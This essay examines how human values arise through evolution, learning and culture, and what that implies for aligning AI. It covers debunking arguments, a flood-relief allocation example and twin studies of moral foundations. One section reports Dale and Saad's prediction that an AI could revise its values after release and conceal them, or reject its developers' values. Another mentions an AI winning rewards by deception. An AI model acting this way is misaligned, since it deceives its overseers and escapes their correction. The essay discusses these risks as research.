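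Cecilia Heyes gives culture an even larger role. The usual theory is that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules about what others allow or forbid. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes proposes a cultural-evolutionary alternative that she thinks fits the evidence better. If she is right, culture may supply both the norms and some of the mechanisms for learning them. Her account could still be compatible with Byrnes's Approval Reward, because a general liking for approval is not a mechanism for processing rules.

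### What each version asks of a designer

Pope and Turner advise studying how people's values form. Evolution produced humans once, but billions of people have each acquired values, and researchers can watch this happen and sometimes intervene. Pope at first gave human learning about 60% of the weight, and evolution about 4%, as evidence on how training would shape an AI's values. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

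Turner hopes that developers can choose rewards that make an AI cooperative, much as rewards from other people help make a child kind. A reader objected that children learn among people who can often tell when they are being deceptive, while a powerful AI might learn to win its rewards by deception. Turner answered that the rewards matter, not the balance of power between the parties. But whoever gives the rewards has to know when the AI has earned them, so the balance of power matters at least indirectly.

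Byrnes would reverse-engineer the social drives first. He expects an AI to lack them unless researchers work out how they operate and persuade developers to include them. Even then, an AI with human drives would learn in conditions unlike any childhood and could end up with values unlike ours. The three girls differed a good deal even though they had the same drives and all had human childhoods.

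All these views also imply that AI will change the target. If people learn values partly from approval, chatbots that flatter them become part of their upbringing. If signs of threat make morality more exclusive, an AI that selects the news could narrow people's concern without making anyone less safe, because belief in danger may be enough. The designer then has to decide whether the system should follow the values that result. (Formal models of changing values treat this problem directly.)

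### Whether moral reversals rule out a stable compass

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, draw the stronger conclusion that it is "conceptually incoherent" to expect language models to show a stable, universal moral compass. They describe morality as a social operating system and argue that different conditions select for different versions of it. Their main recent example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when people in many liberal democracies who refused to share data about their movements soon came to seem irresponsible rather than principled. Lockdowns and border closures that separated families also became acceptable. They also cite older cases, such as societies that abandoned elderly members when food was scarce.

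The pandemic example doesn't establish this, because fixed weights can produce opposite verdicts when the facts change. Suppose someone gives preventing harm a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 3, and shares location data only when the harm prevented, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the weight on privacy. The same weights lead this person to refuse in an ordinary winter, when sharing prevents one unit of harm, and to agree in a pandemic, when it prevents five.

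The weights may also have changed, and the person's behavior in the next ordinary winter would show whether they had. If P had fallen to 0.5, the person would go on sharing data, but if it were still 3, they would stop. Researchers could also have asked the same people about the same imaginary epidemic before and after the real one. Sornette and colleagues rely on shifts in policy and public argument, which can't separate the two explanations. They describe the limits on movement and protest as temporary, which fits unchanged weights rather better, although emergency laws also lapse for other reasons.

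Their list also includes caste systems and honour killings. These are harder to explain as the same value weights applied to different facts, since people in similar material conditions have both defended and condemned them. Such disagreement counts against a shared morality, but an AI with a stable moral compass that many people reject would be contentious but still coherent. Sornette and colleagues also cite Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective ranking meets a small set of reasonable conditions. The theorem would apply even if nobody's values ever changed.

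They grant that morality has a biological anchor in the avoidance of suffering, and that four ways of relating to others (sharing, ranking, taking equal turns and trading at a rate) appear across societies. Their account therefore leaves something stable for an AI to learn, but it does undermine the case for a list of fixed rules. For example, an AI that had learned in 2019 never to ask people where they had been would have been at odds with most governments a few months later, when they began tracing the contacts of people with Covid-19.

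### How far learning can wander

The usual reply to this view is that learning has limits. *Broad picture of human values*, a post that builds on shard theory, describes the idea that people share a deep utility function, a ranking of outcomes that stays the same across lifetimes and cultures even though behaviour and stated preferences can change arbitrarily. This version is hard to test because no behaviour or answer to a question could count against it. A useful claim about the limits of learning has to name some values that people will not acquire, or will acquire only with great difficulty.

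A moral version of Mineka and Cook's experiment with monkeys and snakes could teach children two invented rules, one in line with a proposed foundation and one against it, with equal praise and repetition. If children in very different societies consistently learned the first rule faster and kept it longer, that would be good evidence of a bound. Faster learning in only one society might just reflect what the children had already picked up at home.

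Researchers can also look for people who reach the same value by different routes. Turner cited people blind from birth as evidence against a circuit at a fixed location. But if they come to care about others as sighted people do, despite very different brain organisation and experience, something is guiding development towards that result. Byrnes's remarks on sociopaths also suggest this. Some sociopaths understand the world perfectly well, and he thinks they lack some of the usual social instincts. If they grew up in ordinary families, then ordinary surroundings are not enough to make a person care about others in the usual way.

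The shared values that Curry and colleagues found across 60 societies are also consistent with bounds, but people may share those values without having inherited them. Communities that tried to raise children without some common concern would be more informative, especially if the concern kept returning against the adults' wishes.

How wide the bounds are matters as much as whether they exist. Suppose every child learns to care about nearby suffering and no community can train this out. The sister's assistant could then assume she cares about both the resident on the floor and her brother, but it would have to learn from her how much each counts.

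## Whether AI should copy evolved intuitions or correct them

Suppose the sister's assistant has learned exactly how much weight she gives to her brother and to the nursing home's residents. It still has to decide whether to act on those weights unchanged. A copying system would, so it would leave the message unsent if her loyalty outweighed her concern for the residents. A correcting system would first check whether she has good reason to trust that loyalty, and might give it less weight if she doesn't.

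Advocates of correction give three reasons. An intuition may have evolved through a process that had nothing to do with whether it is right, it may suit conditions that no longer exist, or the people who have it may reject it once they think about it. Each reason needs its own evidence, and the reasons sometimes favour different corrections.

### Debunking arguments

Dale and Saad introduce debunking with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone once slipped you a pill that causes people to believe this. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But you no longer have a reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

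Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out the two premises of such arguments. The causal premise is that people hold a certain value because they find it intuitive, and that evolution explains the intuition. The epistemic premise is that evolution does not track the truth about values. If both are true, people aren't justified in holding the value unless something else supports it.

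The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. Evolution contributed something to every belief because it produced our brains, so the debunker has to show that the evolutionary explanation leaves no room for a process that would have led people to the truth. Kahane thinks the debunker can do this without knowing exactly how a moral disposition evolved, since one that spread by chance would be even less likely to track the truth than one that spread because it was useful. But he also thinks the argument requires strong innate dispositions, and shard theorists doubt that people inherit many of those. If the sister's loyalty comes from growing up with her brother, a debunker would have to show that childhood rewards are a bad guide to morality. Philosophers such as Peter Singer do argue this way about culture. He suggests that people may oppose voluntary euthanasia because they grew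 up in a society that Christianity dominated for two thousand years.

A successful debunking argument removes a reason for believing something, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Debunking the sister's loyalty, for example, wouldn't show that she owes her brother nothing.

Local debunking arguments target particular values. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone onto the track to save five. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher whom Kahane quotes, suggests that selection gave people a strong aversion to hands-on violence, because such violence is ancient, but not to killing someone with a switch. Singer adds that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. Both think this counts against moral rules that forbid pushing regardless of the total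 number of deaths.

Another local argument concerns self-interest. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it rational both to pursue one's own good and to promote everyone's good equally, and he found no way to choose when the two conflict. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argued that the conflict can be settled in favour of impartiality. Evolution easily explains why people find self-interest reasonable, since animals that looked after themselves left more offspring, but it less easily explains a principle of equal concern for strangers.

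Global arguments cover morality or value as a whole. Joyce argues that the moral sense evolved because it helped people cooperate, and that its evolution can be explained without mentioning moral facts. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from judgements that people make almost everywhere, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. The opposite judgement is just as conceivable, but creatures that made it would have left few descendants. She thinks people inherit simpler tendencies shaped by selection, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, rather than finished judgements. If those tendencies had been very different, she argues, our considered judgements would be too. Darwin made much the same point when he wrote that if people had evolved to live as bees do, unmarried women would think it "a sacred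 duty to kill their brothers".

Street calls the details of her evolutionary account speculative. Kahane also doubts that selection explains all our values equally well, because values vary so much between and within cultures. He thinks that if we can roughly estimate how much evolution influenced each value, we should lower our confidence in it correspondingly. For the sister's assistant, that would mean a smaller L, her weight on loyalty, but nobody knows how to calculate how much smaller.

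### What debunking could do to alignment

The alignment problem presupposes that some values are the right ones to give an AI, and that people can find out roughly what they are. Dale and Saad point out that an evolutionary argument against all value judgements could undermine this presupposition. Telling the AI to do whatever is truly right, without saying what that is, wouldn't avoid the problem, because the judgement that an AI should follow this instruction is itself a value judgement. Even if the argument is bad, an engineer whose evidence misleadingly suggests that evolution has debunked her values shouldn't simply carry on building them into a machine.

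Dale and Saad say global arguments are arguably the least plausible kind, because accepting one means giving up so many beliefs at once. Local arguments leave most values intact and allow a designer to correct the rest. The size of the error also matters, because if our moral ideas are only slightly wrong, an AI that acted on them would do tolerably well.

Even if designers want to avoid moral philosophy and aim at whatever people prefer, debunking would limit what counts as a good solution. People might prefer an AI that considers evidence about where their values came from. If the target comes from a vote or another way of combining preferences, debunking could affect whose preferences are included. Someone whose views came entirely from discredited beliefs about outsiders might be excluded. It could also affect the choice of procedure, since our idea of a fair vote may have evolved because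 it made cooperation easier.

Dale and Saad's most unusual concern is that an AI capable of philosophy could change its own values after encountering these arguments. Removing the arguments from its training data might not prevent this, because their premises, about evolution and about evidence, are scattered through much human writing, and an AI trained without those premises would be worse at many other things. The AI might also notice the gap and conclude that its developers had hidden the arguments because they were good. An AI that had passed every test could first encounter the arguments after release, then acquire new values and conceal them.

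Training the AI on the arguments is risky too. An AI that accepted every debunking argument would soon have values nobody intended. One that learned to accept only the good ones would have to generalise from examples, and could do so badly. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that people rank humans above other animals because of tribal tendencies. An AI that had learned to accept his argument might also discard everything else it traced to them, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. It could also seek out arguments that would leave it with values that were easier to satisfy. And it could use the same reasoning to reject the values its developers gave it, since they too are products of natural selection, and people often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth.

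These are predictions, and Dale and Saad offer no experiment in which an AI behaved this way. Today's language models learned from texts that include plenty of moral philosophy, but a model can explain an argument without changing its goals because of it. The worry is more plausible for a system that revises its goals by reasoning about them, which is close to what designers would be building if they wanted an AI to correct human values.

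### Sugar and faraway children

Evolutionary mismatch is a reason to correct evolved intuitions that doesn't depend on any claim about moral truth. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors find energy when sweet food was scarce, but it can lead to diabetes when there's a supermarket nearby. Dearnaley wants a definition of human values to identify such errors, and expects more of them as AI makes the world less like the one in which those values evolved.

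The sugar case is convincing because nearly everyone who likes sugar also wants to stay healthy. An AI that planned meals could cut down on sugar, and most users would agree that it was acting on their values.

As a moral example, Greene asks us to suppose that faraway children fail to move us only because our ancestors could never have interacted with people so far away. We can now send these children money in a minute, yet we feel much as our ancestors would have. Greene is uncomfortable claiming that it is perfectly justified to live in luxury and ignore them while admitting that his indifference is an accident of evolution.

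But the comparison with sugar fails in an important way. Diabetes harms the person with the sweet tooth, so the taste no longer serves the function it evolved for. Ignoring distant children doesn't leave the person who ignores them with fewer descendants, so by the biological standard nothing has gone wrong. The indifference is an error only if people ought to care about children in need wherever they live. That is a moral premise, and a designer can't get it from biology. A theory of mismatch can help her find likely errors, but she needs a moral premise to establish that they are errors.

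### Intuitions that people disown

People sometimes decide for themselves which evolved intuitions to correct. Street points out that we can notice a tendency in ourselves, step back from it and decide to fight it. Her example is the tendency to treat out-group members worse than members of one's own group. Selection probably favoured this tendency because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to help in return, but more and more people think that group membership is no reason to treat someone worse.

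A manager might realise that she rates job applicants more highly when they share her accent, and start reading written answers before she meets anyone. An AI that learned from her past ratings would reproduce the bias she is trying to avoid, while one that learned from her new procedure would help her avoid it. This is true whether the bias is innate or learned. Her case is probably the safest kind in which to correct an intuition, because the reasons for overruling it come from the person who has it.

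Reflection gives designers less guidance than they might hope for, because it checks some values against others and doesn't always favour impartiality. The sister might start out thinking that family comes first and conclude that the resident on the floor matters more. Her friend might start with strict impartiality, imagine having a sister who reported him without hesitation, and come to value loyalty more. People may also disown an intuition because their friends look down on it, as Byrnes's account of approval suggests. An AI that waited for people to reflect would make few corrections, while one that predicted what they would conclude after much longer reflection would be attempting something like coherent extrapolated volition.

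### The case for copying

A system that judges as its user does is easier to predict. The sister knows what she would do with an awkward message, so she could guess what her assistant would do with it while she was asleep. If the assistant had corrected its values and then sent the message, she couldn't easily tell whether it had seen something she had missed or had malfunctioned. Developers would face the same difficulty when testing it.

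People may also find an AI that copies evolved intuitions easier to accept, but this depends on what they use it for. Football supporters, for example, don't want a referee who shares the other side's loyalties.

People who want to correct evolved intuitions also have no agreed standard for doing so. Dearnaley starts from the fact that human morality evolved without AI, as do Dale and Saad, but their corrections go in opposite directions. Dearnaley would override the feeling that AIs deserve moral weight, since it evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. Dale and Saad imagine a case in which people are biased against digital minds because their ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with any. They suggest that the bias's evolutionary origin might then undermine the case for excluding those minds from moral concern.

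Machine learning doesn't remove this difficulty. A developer could train an AI to imitate people who respond well to debunking arguments, but experts respond to them in conflicting ways and often don't say what anyone should do in response. Feedback from ordinary users wouldn't help much either. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how a typical adult with no relevant training reacts to such an argument.

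The most serious problem is that debunking some values may also undermine the values used to correct them. Utilitarians often hope that if evolution discredits partiality, impartial concern will survive, because selection would not have favoured it. Kahane compares this to telling a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard that his grass isn't special, and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if selection discredits concern for our relatives and friends, it is hard to see why extending that concern to everyone would be more justified.

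Impartial concern is normally concern for people's well-being, and the belief that pain is bad also has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Kahane's *Evolution and impartiality* (2014) therefore argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot keep both their argument against partiality and the conviction that suffering is bad. Andes's *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (2019) likewise argues that rational benevolence is as open to debunking as rational self-interest. Crisp's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which shares its title with de Lazari-Radek and Singer's article, finds egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism but still recommends a more sceptical approach than theirs.

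Street's evolutionary argument could also undermine reasoning itself. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from Selim Berker's Harvard seminar, presents a common objection to her. If her argument counts against objective reasons for action, it also seems to count against objective reasons for belief, and many philosophers find it absurd that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes. Street thinks her argument probably does extend to reasons for belief. An AI that used the argument to revise its values would then rely on standards of evidence that the same argument calls into question.

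The eugenics movement is another reason for caution about correcting moral intuitions. In the early twentieth century, many scientists and reformers believed that sympathy for the weak was holding back the improvement of the species. More than half of the American states passed eugenic laws, and doctors sterilised tens of thousands of people under them. The reformers thought they were replacing sentiment with science, but the ordinary feeling that forced sterilisation is cruel was a better guide.

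### Replies from the correctors

People who favor correction can answer that uncorrected intuitions have a terrible history too. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral track record suggests that an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. An AI that had copied the views of free citizens in a slaveholding society would have helped them run that society. Eugenics is a mixed example, because its supporters acted partly on contempt for poor and disabled people, which did not come from science. Later generations also made a correction when they reconsidered eugenics laws and rejected them.

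Copying human intuitions also requires choosing which ones to copy. Few designers would want to copy those of sadists. A designer who leaves sadists out, or who chooses between the judgements people make when calm and those they make when angry, is already applying some standard. She may defend that standard more easily if she states it openly.

The eugenics case is still a good reason to make corrections small and reversible, and Dale and Saad want an AI to err towards changing its values too little. Their reason is an asymmetry. A wrong change could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, even one that had been safe, but a right change would not be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most mistakes but must not adopt a goal that destroys her future. In practice, they would have the AI keep its values by default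 and ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action, and they would make sure that people could correct it later. (They also propose a parliament of AIs, which is one of several procedures for cases where the standard is in dispute.)

This cautious approach is in tension with what they say about the track record. If human preferences are as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, an AI that mostly leaves them alone is not obviously safe. Their best answer is probably that people can keep criticising a flawed AI that accepts correction, but may never be able to repair a bad change in one that resists it. Even so, the people harmed by the existing flaws have to wait for them to be corrected.

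### A flood fund

When an AI corrects people's partiality in giving aid, the result depends heavily on the kind of correction. Suppose donors have put $100,000 into a flood relief fund and an AI decides how to spend it. Rehousing a family costs $500 in the donors' own region and $100 in a distant country. Both places have more homeless families than the fund could help. The AI infers from the donors' past choices that they value helping one local family as much as helping eight distant ones.

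| System | Value of $500 spent locally | Value of $500 spent abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the donors' weight of 8 | 1 family × 8 = 8 | 5 families × 1 = 5 | 200 local families |
| Corrects the weight to 1 | 1 family × 1 = 1 | 5 families × 1 = 5 | 1,000 distant families |

The system that copies the donors' intuitions spends all the money locally, and the donors would recognise the decision as their own. The impartial system helps five times as many families, but none of them are local. Some donors would be furious, and the fund might receive much less next year.

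A third system could ask the donors what they think of the weight they give their neighbours. They might decide that a special duty to neighbours is reasonable, but that part of the weight of eight came from a vague dislike of foreigners, which they disown. The money would stay in the region if the weight fell to six, but all of it would go abroad if the weight fell to four. The donors and the utilitarian can therefore disagree about the right weight and still agree to send the money abroad, as long as both put it below five. Close to five, though, a small error in the correction would redirect the whole fund, so a cautious system ought to show the donors the calculation before it spends anything.

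Debunking may show that the donors' preference for local families is an accident of evolution, but Kahane points out that the donors could respond either by caring about distant families as much as local ones or by caring about neither. An egoist could argue that their willingness to make sacrifices for anyone is also an accident. If the AI accepted this argument, it should return the money. Hardly anyone would want that, because people are sure that it is bad for a family to be homeless. The donors held that conviction before anyone mentioned evolution, and it, rather than the debunking, supports the impartial correction.

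Dale and Saad's worry about bad generalisation also applies. The AI might learn to discount favouritism and then advise one of the donors to send the money for her daughter's dental care abroad. But she could reject favouritism towards her region and still think parents owe their own children something extra.

### Realism and constructivism

Whether the donors' partiality can be mistaken depends partly on what makes a moral claim true. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, even after reflection. Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on people's own attitudes. In the version Street describes, a judgement about a person's reasons is true if it would survive that person checking all their values against one another and the facts. When the values fit together, philosophers say they are in reflective equilibrium.

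Street argues that moral realists must explain how selection is related to moral truth, and that neither available answer works. If there is no relation, our values could match moral truth only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda with only the wind and tides setting its course. Realists may reply that people can correct their values through reflection, but reflection tests some values against others. If selection distorted nearly all of them, Street says, reflection would mostly test distorted values against other distorted values.

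The realist's other answer is that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. Street offers a simpler explanation. Ancestors who felt they had to care for their children did so and left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. An animal benefits from knowing about a cliff because it might otherwise fall off, but nobody has explained what would happen to an animal that failed to notice a moral truth. The realist's explanation also fits badly with bias against outsiders, which is widespread even though most realists think it is mistaken.

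Some realists think Street's dilemma does not weaken their position. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. If this is right, realists can keep using whatever evidence they had for their moral views, and they have the strongest case for correcting evolved intuitions, since on their view the flood fund's donors could all be wrong about how to treat distant families even if each had thought about it carefully. But a realist who accepts Street's argument has no reason to trust either the donors' weight of eight or the utilitarian's weight of one.

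Constructivists don't think a value's evolutionary origin discredits it. Street thinks breaking our bones is bad because selection led us to regard it as bad and that judgement survives when we test it against our other values. She applies the same test to bias against outsiders, which may fail it. A person who would give up the bias in reflective equilibrium is mistaken to act on it. A constructivist designer should therefore correct people's values, but only where their other values support the correction.

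Debunking still matters under constructivism, as Dale and Saad show with the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief after learning why people evolved to feel that way. For this person, evidence about evolution counts against the belief even on a constructivist view. Constructivism is also supposed to be true whatever people think of it, so a debunker can ask whether evolution made us good at judging such theories. Designers can't adopt constructivism just because it makes alignment easier, since a convenient theory may be false.

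Debunking arguments assume that there are objective values that our beliefs could get wrong. Kahane concludes that someone who switched to realism might therefore have to give up particular moral beliefs without learning anything new about the cases they concern. For the same reason, an AI that changed its mind about whether values are objective could start spending the flood fund differently.

The constructivist version also has a practical difficulty. If two donors share an account and partiality survives reflection for only one of them, no single weight on partiality is correct for both when allocating the money.

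## Whether moral foundation scores are inherited and stay the same within a person

Two donors to the flood fund may give different weight to their neighbours because they inherited different temperaments, grew up with different lessons, or, in one case, filled in the form on a bad day. An AI can reduce the effect of a bad day by asking again and averaging the answers, but any lasting difference between the donors will remain. Psychologists compare twins to look for inherited differences, and give the same people the same questionnaire more than once to look for lasting ones.

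### What heritability measures

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a trait is due to genetic differences, not how innate the trait is. Genes give people ten fingers, but most adults who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is close to zero. Similarly, if everyone inherited an equally strong concern for a crying child, genes would explain none of the differences between people in that concern. Heritability would therefore be near zero both for a fully shared evolved core and for a value that people learned entirely from their surroundings.

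The political scientist Kevin Smith overlooked this when he and his colleagues found little heritability in moral foundation scores. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*, he suggested that moral intuitions come from "your social environment and your unique experiences, not evolution". His result can't rule out an evolved origin, but it does bear on the narrower claim that people differ in their politics partly because they are born with different moral leanings.

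To estimate heritability, researchers compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let A be the share of the variation in scores that comes from genes, and C the share that comes from the twins' common home. If a common home makes both kinds of twins alike to the same degree, the correlations between twins should be:

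r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

The difference between the two correlations is A/2, so doubling it gives the heritability, h²:

h² = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

If loyalty scores correlate at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.30 in fraternal twins, heritability is 0.40 and the shared home accounts for 0.10 of the variation. The remaining 0.50 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including their separate experiences and any error in the questionnaire.

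That error can hide a genetic influence. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't error. With a reliability of 0.5, the same twins' scores would correlate at only 0.25 and 0.15, and the formula would give a heritability of 0.20 instead of 0.40. In a study of 300 pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.51, compared with about 0.13 to 0.67 for an error-free questionnaire. Because the first interval includes zero, a researcher would report no significant heritability for a trait that is 40% heritable.

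Measurement error also makes people look more changeable than they are. If nobody's loyalty changed at all between two surveys with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the two sets of scores would still correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59.

### The Australian twins

*Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith, Alford and colleagues, 2017) tested three predictions drawn from moral foundations theory: that people's foundations are fairly stable, that changes in them lead to changes in politics, and that they are partly heritable. Australian twins answered questionnaires in about 2008 and again in about 2010. Individuals' scores changed substantially between the surveys, and these changes did little to explain changes in political attitudes. There was also little evidence that the foundations were heritable.

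In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt replied that the 2008 questionnaire was too poor to support these conclusions. It had ten questions, two for each foundation, and each asked how relevant a consideration was to the respondent's moral judgements. Haidt thinks this format measures people's theories about themselves more than their intuitions. He and his colleagues had also dropped three of the ten questions when they shortened their original list of 40 to make MFQ-1.

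To measure the effect, Haidt took the answers of 28,596 people who had completed all 40 questions and scored them in three ways. The reliability figures below are alphas, which estimate a scale's reliability from how strongly the answers to its questions correlate.

| Questions per foundation | Average reliability | Average strength of correlation with ideology |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (MFQ-1) | 0.739 | 0.445 |
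| 4 (a 20-question version) | 0.706 | 0.401 |
| 2 (the 2008 twin survey) | 0.532 | 0.286 |

Smith and colleagues measured ideology with 23 questions. Haidt compared this to having his eight-year-old son draw one mountain while Haidt photographed another, then repeating this two years later. The drawn mountain would seem to have changed much more than the photographed one.

Smith and colleagues had defended their short scales by showing that the two-question scores had correlations of 0.73 to 0.88 with scores from four questions. But the four questions included those two, and when Haidt made the same comparison with random digits, he got a correlation of 0.74.

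Haidt's criticism weakens the finding about stability most, because any comparison across the two years depends on the poorer survey. It weakens the finding about heritability less, because in 2010 the researchers used the 20-question version, which Haidt accepts as the shortest worth using. He still considered the measurement poor in both surveys.

Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalysed the questionnaire data in a way that deliberately favoured finding a genetic influence. They ignored the division into five foundations and any differences between the sexes, and removed every question on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. Even so, heritability was 0.12 to 0.14 for the ten questions and 0.23 to 0.24 for the twenty, and models with no genetic influence fitted the data equally well.

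Correcting for measurement error is unlikely to make these figures large. Dividing 0.24 by the reliability of 0.706 that Haidt found for four-question scales gives 0.34, and a score that combines more questions would need less correction. Genes may still have an influence, even though a model without them fit equally well. These twins' answers weren't enough to distinguish a heritability of 0.24 from zero, and the example with 300 pairs suggests how easily that can happen.

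Twin studies did detect genetic influence on another kind of moral judgement. Smith and Hatemi found consistent and significant heritability in responses to moral dilemmas that set one life against several. A later Australian twin study by the psychologist Timothy Bates, described in PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, separated two attitudes that are easily confused in such dilemmas. Willingness to harm someone for a greater good was 42% heritable, and impartial concern for everyone's well-being was 58% heritable. The genetic influences on the two were largely independent, so someone who inherits a leaning towards impartiality may still be unwilling to harm one person to save others.

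These results make it less likely that all moral differences come from upbringing, but they don't show that foundation scores are inherited. Haidt himself agrees that many of the questionnaire's items measure attitudes that people construct on top of their foundations. If so, the heritability of the scores, whether low or high, is poor evidence about whether the foundations themselves are inherited.

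*The quantitative genetics of disgust sensitivity* examined 1,041 female twins and 170 of their siblings, and attributed roughly half of the variation in disgust at pathogens, sex and moral offences to genes. If girls who inherit a strong reaction to rot learn purity rules more readily, as Byrnes's account of innate drives would allow, purity scores would be partly heritable even without an inherited purity foundation. Twin studies can't distinguish this from the inherited first draft that Graham and colleagues describe.

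### Heritable factors behind the scores

The strongest evidence that foundation scores are heritable comes from *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2022), which combined two independent twin studies with 2,020 participants in all. The researchers applied the twin comparison both to each scale separately and to what the scales have in common. People who score high on loyalty also tend to score high on authority and purity, so they treated what these three scales share as a binding factor. They treated what care and fairness share as an individualizing factor, and what all five share as a general factor.

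They estimated the heritability of the binding factor at 66%, the individualizing factor at 49% and the general factor at 40%. With 505 identical and 505 fraternal twin pairs, the simple twin formula would give an estimate of 49% a margin of about 20 percentage points on either side. A model that analyses all the scales together can be more precise.

These figures are much higher than Smith and Hatemi's partly because they measure the heritability of factors shared between scales, not of the scores that a designer would see. Random error in the loyalty scale is unrelated to random error in the authority scale, so most of it stays out of the factor that the two share. If the binding factor accounted for 40% of the variation in loyalty scores, genes acting through it would explain 0.40 × 0.66, or about 26%, of that variation.

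The evidence for five separate inherited foundations is weaker. Zakharin and Bates report genetic influences specific to care, fairness and purity in their abstract, but their discussion says that three of the five specific effects were not significant, which would leave only two. They suggest that people may learn distinctions such as that between loyalty and authority entirely from experience, but they think it equally plausible that their sample and shortened questionnaires were inadequate to detect separate genetic effects.

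Their general factor is also ambiguous. It could be overall moral concern or a habit of giving high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about, which would be no use as an alignment target even if it were heritable. Haidt had noticed that some people rated everything high on the relevance questions and others rated everything lower. Zakharin and Bates (2021) also allowed for this habit in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, where they labelled their model's general factor "general/acquiescence".

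In that earlier work, with 11,496 participants, they found that no previously proposed model of MFQ-1 fitted the answers adequately. Their own model split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. The two could differ in heritability, and only loyalty to clan would help the sister's assistant understand how she feels about her brother.

If the binding factor is 66% heritable, designers shouldn't expect people with similar childhoods to converge on the same weights. This counts against a shared target within the populations studied. The estimate is little evidence about what causes differences between populations, because the twins in each pair grew up in the same society. Upbringing could still explain the whole difference between the average Brahmin's purity score and the average American's.

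### Doubts about the twin method

All these estimates depend on the assumption that a shared home affects both kinds of twins equally. If identical twins' surroundings are more alike than fraternal twins', their correlation rises for reasons other than genes. The formula doubles this error, so an excess of 0.05 in their correlation adds 0.10 to the estimated heritability. The assumption is especially doubtful for morality because identical twins may spend more time together and share more friends, and so learn from the same people what to admire.

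The online essay *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes how estimates change when researchers relax such assumptions. In American data on IQ, the ordinary twin comparison gave a heritability of 0.56. In 1979, three geneticists reanalysed the data with a model that also used parents, spouses and adopted children, and estimated heritability at 0.33, with another 0.27 for what parents pass on culturally. The essay points out that cultural inheritance can look just like genetic inheritance unless the data include families separated by adoption or fostering.

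People's choice of partner can also bias the estimate. If couples resemble each other genetically, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula underestimates heritability. In a German study of education, the ordinary estimate of 34% rose to 51% on one assumption about how people choose partners but only to 36% on another, and the data weren't enough to show which assumption was right. A Norwegian study of education found that the ordinary estimate was too high and lowered it from 50% to about 41%.

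The figures of 49% and 66% could change considerably if researchers studied more kinds of relatives, because people often marry within their own religion or political camp and many parents deliberately teach their values to their children. The essay's examples concern IQ and education, though, so they don't show that the estimates for moral foundations are wrong, or in which direction.

### Whether politics comes first

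Moral foundations theory suggests that people become liberals or conservatives partly because of their moral intuitions. People could also adopt a party's politics first and then learn which moral concerns go with it. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested both directions of influence with three datasets from two countries. They found consistent evidence that political attitudes are stable over time, and some evidence that these attitudes predict foundation scores better than the scores predict the attitudes.

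Comparisons of this kind are sensitive to measurement error. Suppose that ideology and loyalty correlate at 0.5, that neither ever changes, and that neither influences the other. A researcher measures both twice, ideology with a reliability of 0.9 and loyalty with a reliability of 0.5. She then predicts each later score from both earlier ones. Earlier ideology gets a weight of 0.19 in predicting later loyalty, while earlier loyalty gets a weight of only 0.04 in predicting later ideology. Ideology seems to be the cause because the first loyalty score measures loyalty poorly, and the ideology score supplies some of the missing information.

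Better questionnaires reduce this illusion but don't remove it. If the reliability of the loyalty scale rose to 0.74, the average Haidt found for six-question scales, the weights would be 0.13 and 0.05. Hatemi and colleagues addressed complaints about the earlier measures and found no support for the idea that poor measurement explained the earlier results. That is a reason to take the direction they found seriously, although they claim only "some evidence" for it.

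Haidt had also objected in his review that ideology is a social identity that people are slow to change. Someone who becomes more compassionate after travelling in a poor country may keep the same party and political label. Stable politics would then show that people are attached to a label, not that the label produced their morals. A reader of Hatemi and colleagues' summary raised a third possibility, that early experience produces both people's politics and their morals.

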